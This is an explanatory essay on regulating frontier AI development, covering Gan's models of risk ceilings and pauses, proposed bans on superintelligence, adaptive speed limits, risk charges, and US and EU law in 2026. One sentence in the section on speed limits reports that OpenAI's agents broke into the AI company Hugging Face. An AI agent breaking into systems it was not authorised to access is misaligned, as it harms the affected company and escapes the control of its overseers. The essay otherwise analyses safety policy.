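A government might promise both to enforce the ceiling and to limit the delay to a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it nearly six times. At the fitted productivity, this takes about 17 months even if all computing power goes to safety. With the delay limited to a year, the whole transition can last at most 30 months. If the productivity of safety research is less than 0.57 times the fitted value, no plan can keep both promises.

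Gan's best-known plan has three steps:

1. For 12 months the company uses all of its computing power for safety research, and its models get no more capable.
2. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so an eighth of it can do the research that half of it could have done a year earlier.
3. The company follows its original development path a year late and uses the other seven eighths for safety.

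Both promises hold under this plan if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. At 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a 75 percent chance at full speed, but that figure assumes the fitted productivity, at which his plan would leave only a 2 percent chance. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the fitted value, he can't say whether some other plan would work.

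Customers would get nothing for 30 months. Gan puts the cost at only 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, because services are worth much more after the transition. The cost would be 43 percent if the transition took 36 months at full speed. If half of the early safety knowledge became useless as models grew stronger, the plan would need productivity of at least 1.07 times the fitted value.

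All of these results show what the AI Futures Project's judgments imply, not how dangerous AI is. Gan cites forecasters who put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and Grace's survey of researchers, which has lower medians. If the full-speed risk were 5 percent, the hazard would peak at about 0.044 a month, and the 0.0492 ceiling would never slow anyone down. The ceiling would have to be 0.0018 to limit development to the same extent.

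### When a pause is worth taking

During a pause the step hazard is zero, but existing models can still cause a catastrophe. Suppose a company afterwards continues exactly as it would have done. Then for a short pause

hazard saved per month = knowledge gained × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still

At the start of Gan's scenario, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It becomes negative shortly before month 16, when the current model is already dangerous and little of the risk is still to come.

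What companies do during a pause matters more than the pause itself. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause lowers the risk from 75 to about 20 percent if the freed computing power goes to safety research, but only to 63 percent if all computing power goes to serving customers. The AI Futures Project's first option is a pause of the second kind, which is easy to verify, and the group sees it mainly as a stopgap.

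Even if safety research achieved nothing, a year's pause at the start would lower the risk by about 5 percentage points, because computing power would keep growing and the company would later move through the most dangerous levels faster. A pause beginning in month 15 would raise the risk by almost 8 points. Both results assume that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed. If very fast progress is more dangerous than that, the computing power left unused during an early pause could make that pause harmful too.

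In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom generally favours getting close to superintelligence quickly, then pausing briefly before full deployment. He considers mainly the interests of people alive now, and compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

On this view, the benefits of delay must be weighed against the roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population that dies each year. If superintelligence could save everyone still alive but had a 20 percent chance of killing them all, waiting a year would save more people only if it cut that risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Under Gan's assumptions, an early pause would cut it by much more than that. If safety research were useless and computing power did not grow, the reduction would be too small. Someone who also counts future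 generations should accept a much longer delay for the same reduction in risk.

Gan's model gives some support to pausing later. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive, and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start a one-year pause is month 9. But waiting until then lowers the risk only from 30 percent to 27 percent.

### Banning superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The argument for a ban is that nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than people, and that a failure would be permanent. A ban also doesn't require an accurate monthly estimate of risk. Like a safe minimum standard, it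 puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead.

Gan doesn't model a permanent ban, but his figures give a rough idea of when one would help. Suppose companies stopped advancing AI for good once it had automated software engineering, but continued safety research at the usual rate and with the fitted productivity. The total risk from then on would be about 3 percent, versus 2 percent under his careful plan, so a ban would give up the benefits of stronger AI without making people safer. If safety research achieved nothing, a ban would leave a 25 percent risk over ten years, far below the 75 percent at full speed. The case for a ban is strongest if safety research is failing, though the cumulative risk from existing models would also reach 75 percent after about 49 years. These figures depend on Gan's assumption that the danger ends once the transition is complete, which favours finishing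 it.

The most obvious objection to a ban is that it gives up the benefits of superintelligence. In Jones's calculations, halving the death rate could justify a large risk if lives today are what matter. A ban also requires a legal definition of superintelligence that inspectors can apply before anyone has built it. A limit on computing power is easier to check, but the same limit allows more capable systems as researchers find more efficient methods.

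In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) argue that stopping too early also limits what people can learn from using a technology. They consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. That attack weakens their evidence, but people can also learn from it.

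#### Rivals

A limit on one company may achieve little. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that race for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Gan fitted the model so that they finish in 18 months with a 75 percent risk. If a common rule set the pace that was best for the three together, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1 percent. When only one company slows to that pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

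A strong enough fear of catastrophe might stop a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can race, slow down or pause at any time. When the hazard is high, holding back can be an equilibrium but constant racing can't. At intermediate hazards both can be equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. The companies also have to agree that the hazard is high, and optimistic developers may not.

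The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It expects that if the United States paused alone, China would need about a year to catch up, because Chinese companies copy much of their progress from American models. An international agreement could allow a pause of years or even decades, but each side would have to let the other inspect its data centres.

### Gradual adoption and speed limits

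A government can let people adopt AI gradually as they learn about it, instead of banning it or allowing adoption at full speed. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that raises productivity but might turn out to be dangerous, and that some industries couldn't abandon afterwards. In their model, the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and faster as the danger looks less likely. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Taxing every industry at the same rate helps but generally isn't enough, because industries differ in how much harm they could do.

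In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that people also learn by using the technology, and that the developer may know more than the regulator. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company can scale up in each period and which the regulator adjusts as it learns. For example, the regulator might let a company double the computing power for its largest model this year, then allow more or less next year depending on what happens.

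In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a regulator limits how fast a developer can go. The developer is keener on the technology than society is, because it ignores some of the harm or keeps more of the gains. If it goes slower than the limit, it must have learned something that would worry society too, so the regulator has no reason to object. If it wants to go faster, the limit stops it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives the best possible result in the worst case, whatever the developer privately learns. It is also the only rule with this property that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. They don't say how high the limit should be, and their model has only one developer, so it leaves out racing between developers.

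### A charge below the ceiling

A government could also charge companies for the risks they take and set a limit on risk that they can't pay to exceed. Suppose the charge is again $3.4 billion for each one-in-a-million chance of extinction, and the limit is a one-in-a-million chance per month. A company can choose between three ways of working.

| Method | Assessed risk per month | Profit before the charge | Charge | Profit after the charge |
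|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8 in a million | $4 billion | $2.7 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Safer | 0.2 in a million | $3 billion | $0.7 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Fast | 3 in a million | $15 billion | $10.2 billion | $4.8 billion |

With only the ceiling, the company chooses the ordinary method, since it gains nothing from being safer than the law requires. With only the charge, it chooses the fast method. With both, it chooses the safer one.

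If the assessments are right, the ceiling costs society 2.5 billion dollars a month, because the fast method is worth more even after subtracting its expected harm. If the fast method is ten times as dangerous as assessors think, it causes 102 billion dollars of expected harm a month, and the ceiling prevents a large loss. But if assessors have underestimated the danger of every method tenfold, the safer one causes 6.8 billion dollars of expected harm for 3 billion in profit, and still passes both tests. The charge and the ceiling rely on the same assessors, so a limit on something easier to measure, such as computing power, would be a better safeguard against their mistakes.

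If the ceiling were the AI Futures Project's 1 percent a month, the same charge would stop every developer long before the ceiling had any effect. The two differ because the charge is based on the harm to Americans, while the 1 percent is based on what the group thinks the United States could achieve without falling behind China.

Theory also offers a reason not to tax each further step of development below a limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, recommend a fixed fee to start development and a hard quota, with no tax in between. Without a quota, a tax that rises steadily with development can fail very badly, because each month without a disaster can leave the developer just optimistic enough to pay and continue, even when society would want it to stop. A quota prevents this, and a further tax below it could discourage development that society wants.

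In their model, however, the developer chooses only how far to go and can't switch to a safer method, which the charge encourages in the example. A charge below a ceiling is therefore most useful when assessors can reliably tell safer methods from more dangerous ones, even if they are unsure how risky each one is.

### What the law limits

No American or European law in force in autumn 2026 appears to set a maximum probability of catastrophe, a minimum share of computing power for safety, or a speed limit on AI development. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit speed, so in his model the race goes on as before.

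California's SB 53 requires large developers to report their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies mainly on disclosure. The European Union's AI Act goes further by banning certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, and letting the European Commission require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. It doesn't ban superintelligence, and its threshold for training computation triggers extra duties but doesn't limit how much computation a company may use.

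The AI Futures Project believes the American government could already order companies to slow down. Several readers disagreed in comments on its post. One argued that no federal statute explicitly covers training runs or the allocation of computing power, so the government would have to stretch either a law meant to increase wartime production or emergency powers, which the Supreme Court has refused to read as allowing peacetime tariffs. That reader expected a new law and its rules to take four to six years. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. These are readers' opinions, but the first is a serious objection to any plan that depends on acting within a year or two.

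Inspections have a similar problem. METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary, and another reader noted that a company could withdraw such access just when an audit threatened to stop its training. A binding risk ceiling would need to give AI assessors a legal right to enter, as bank examiners have.
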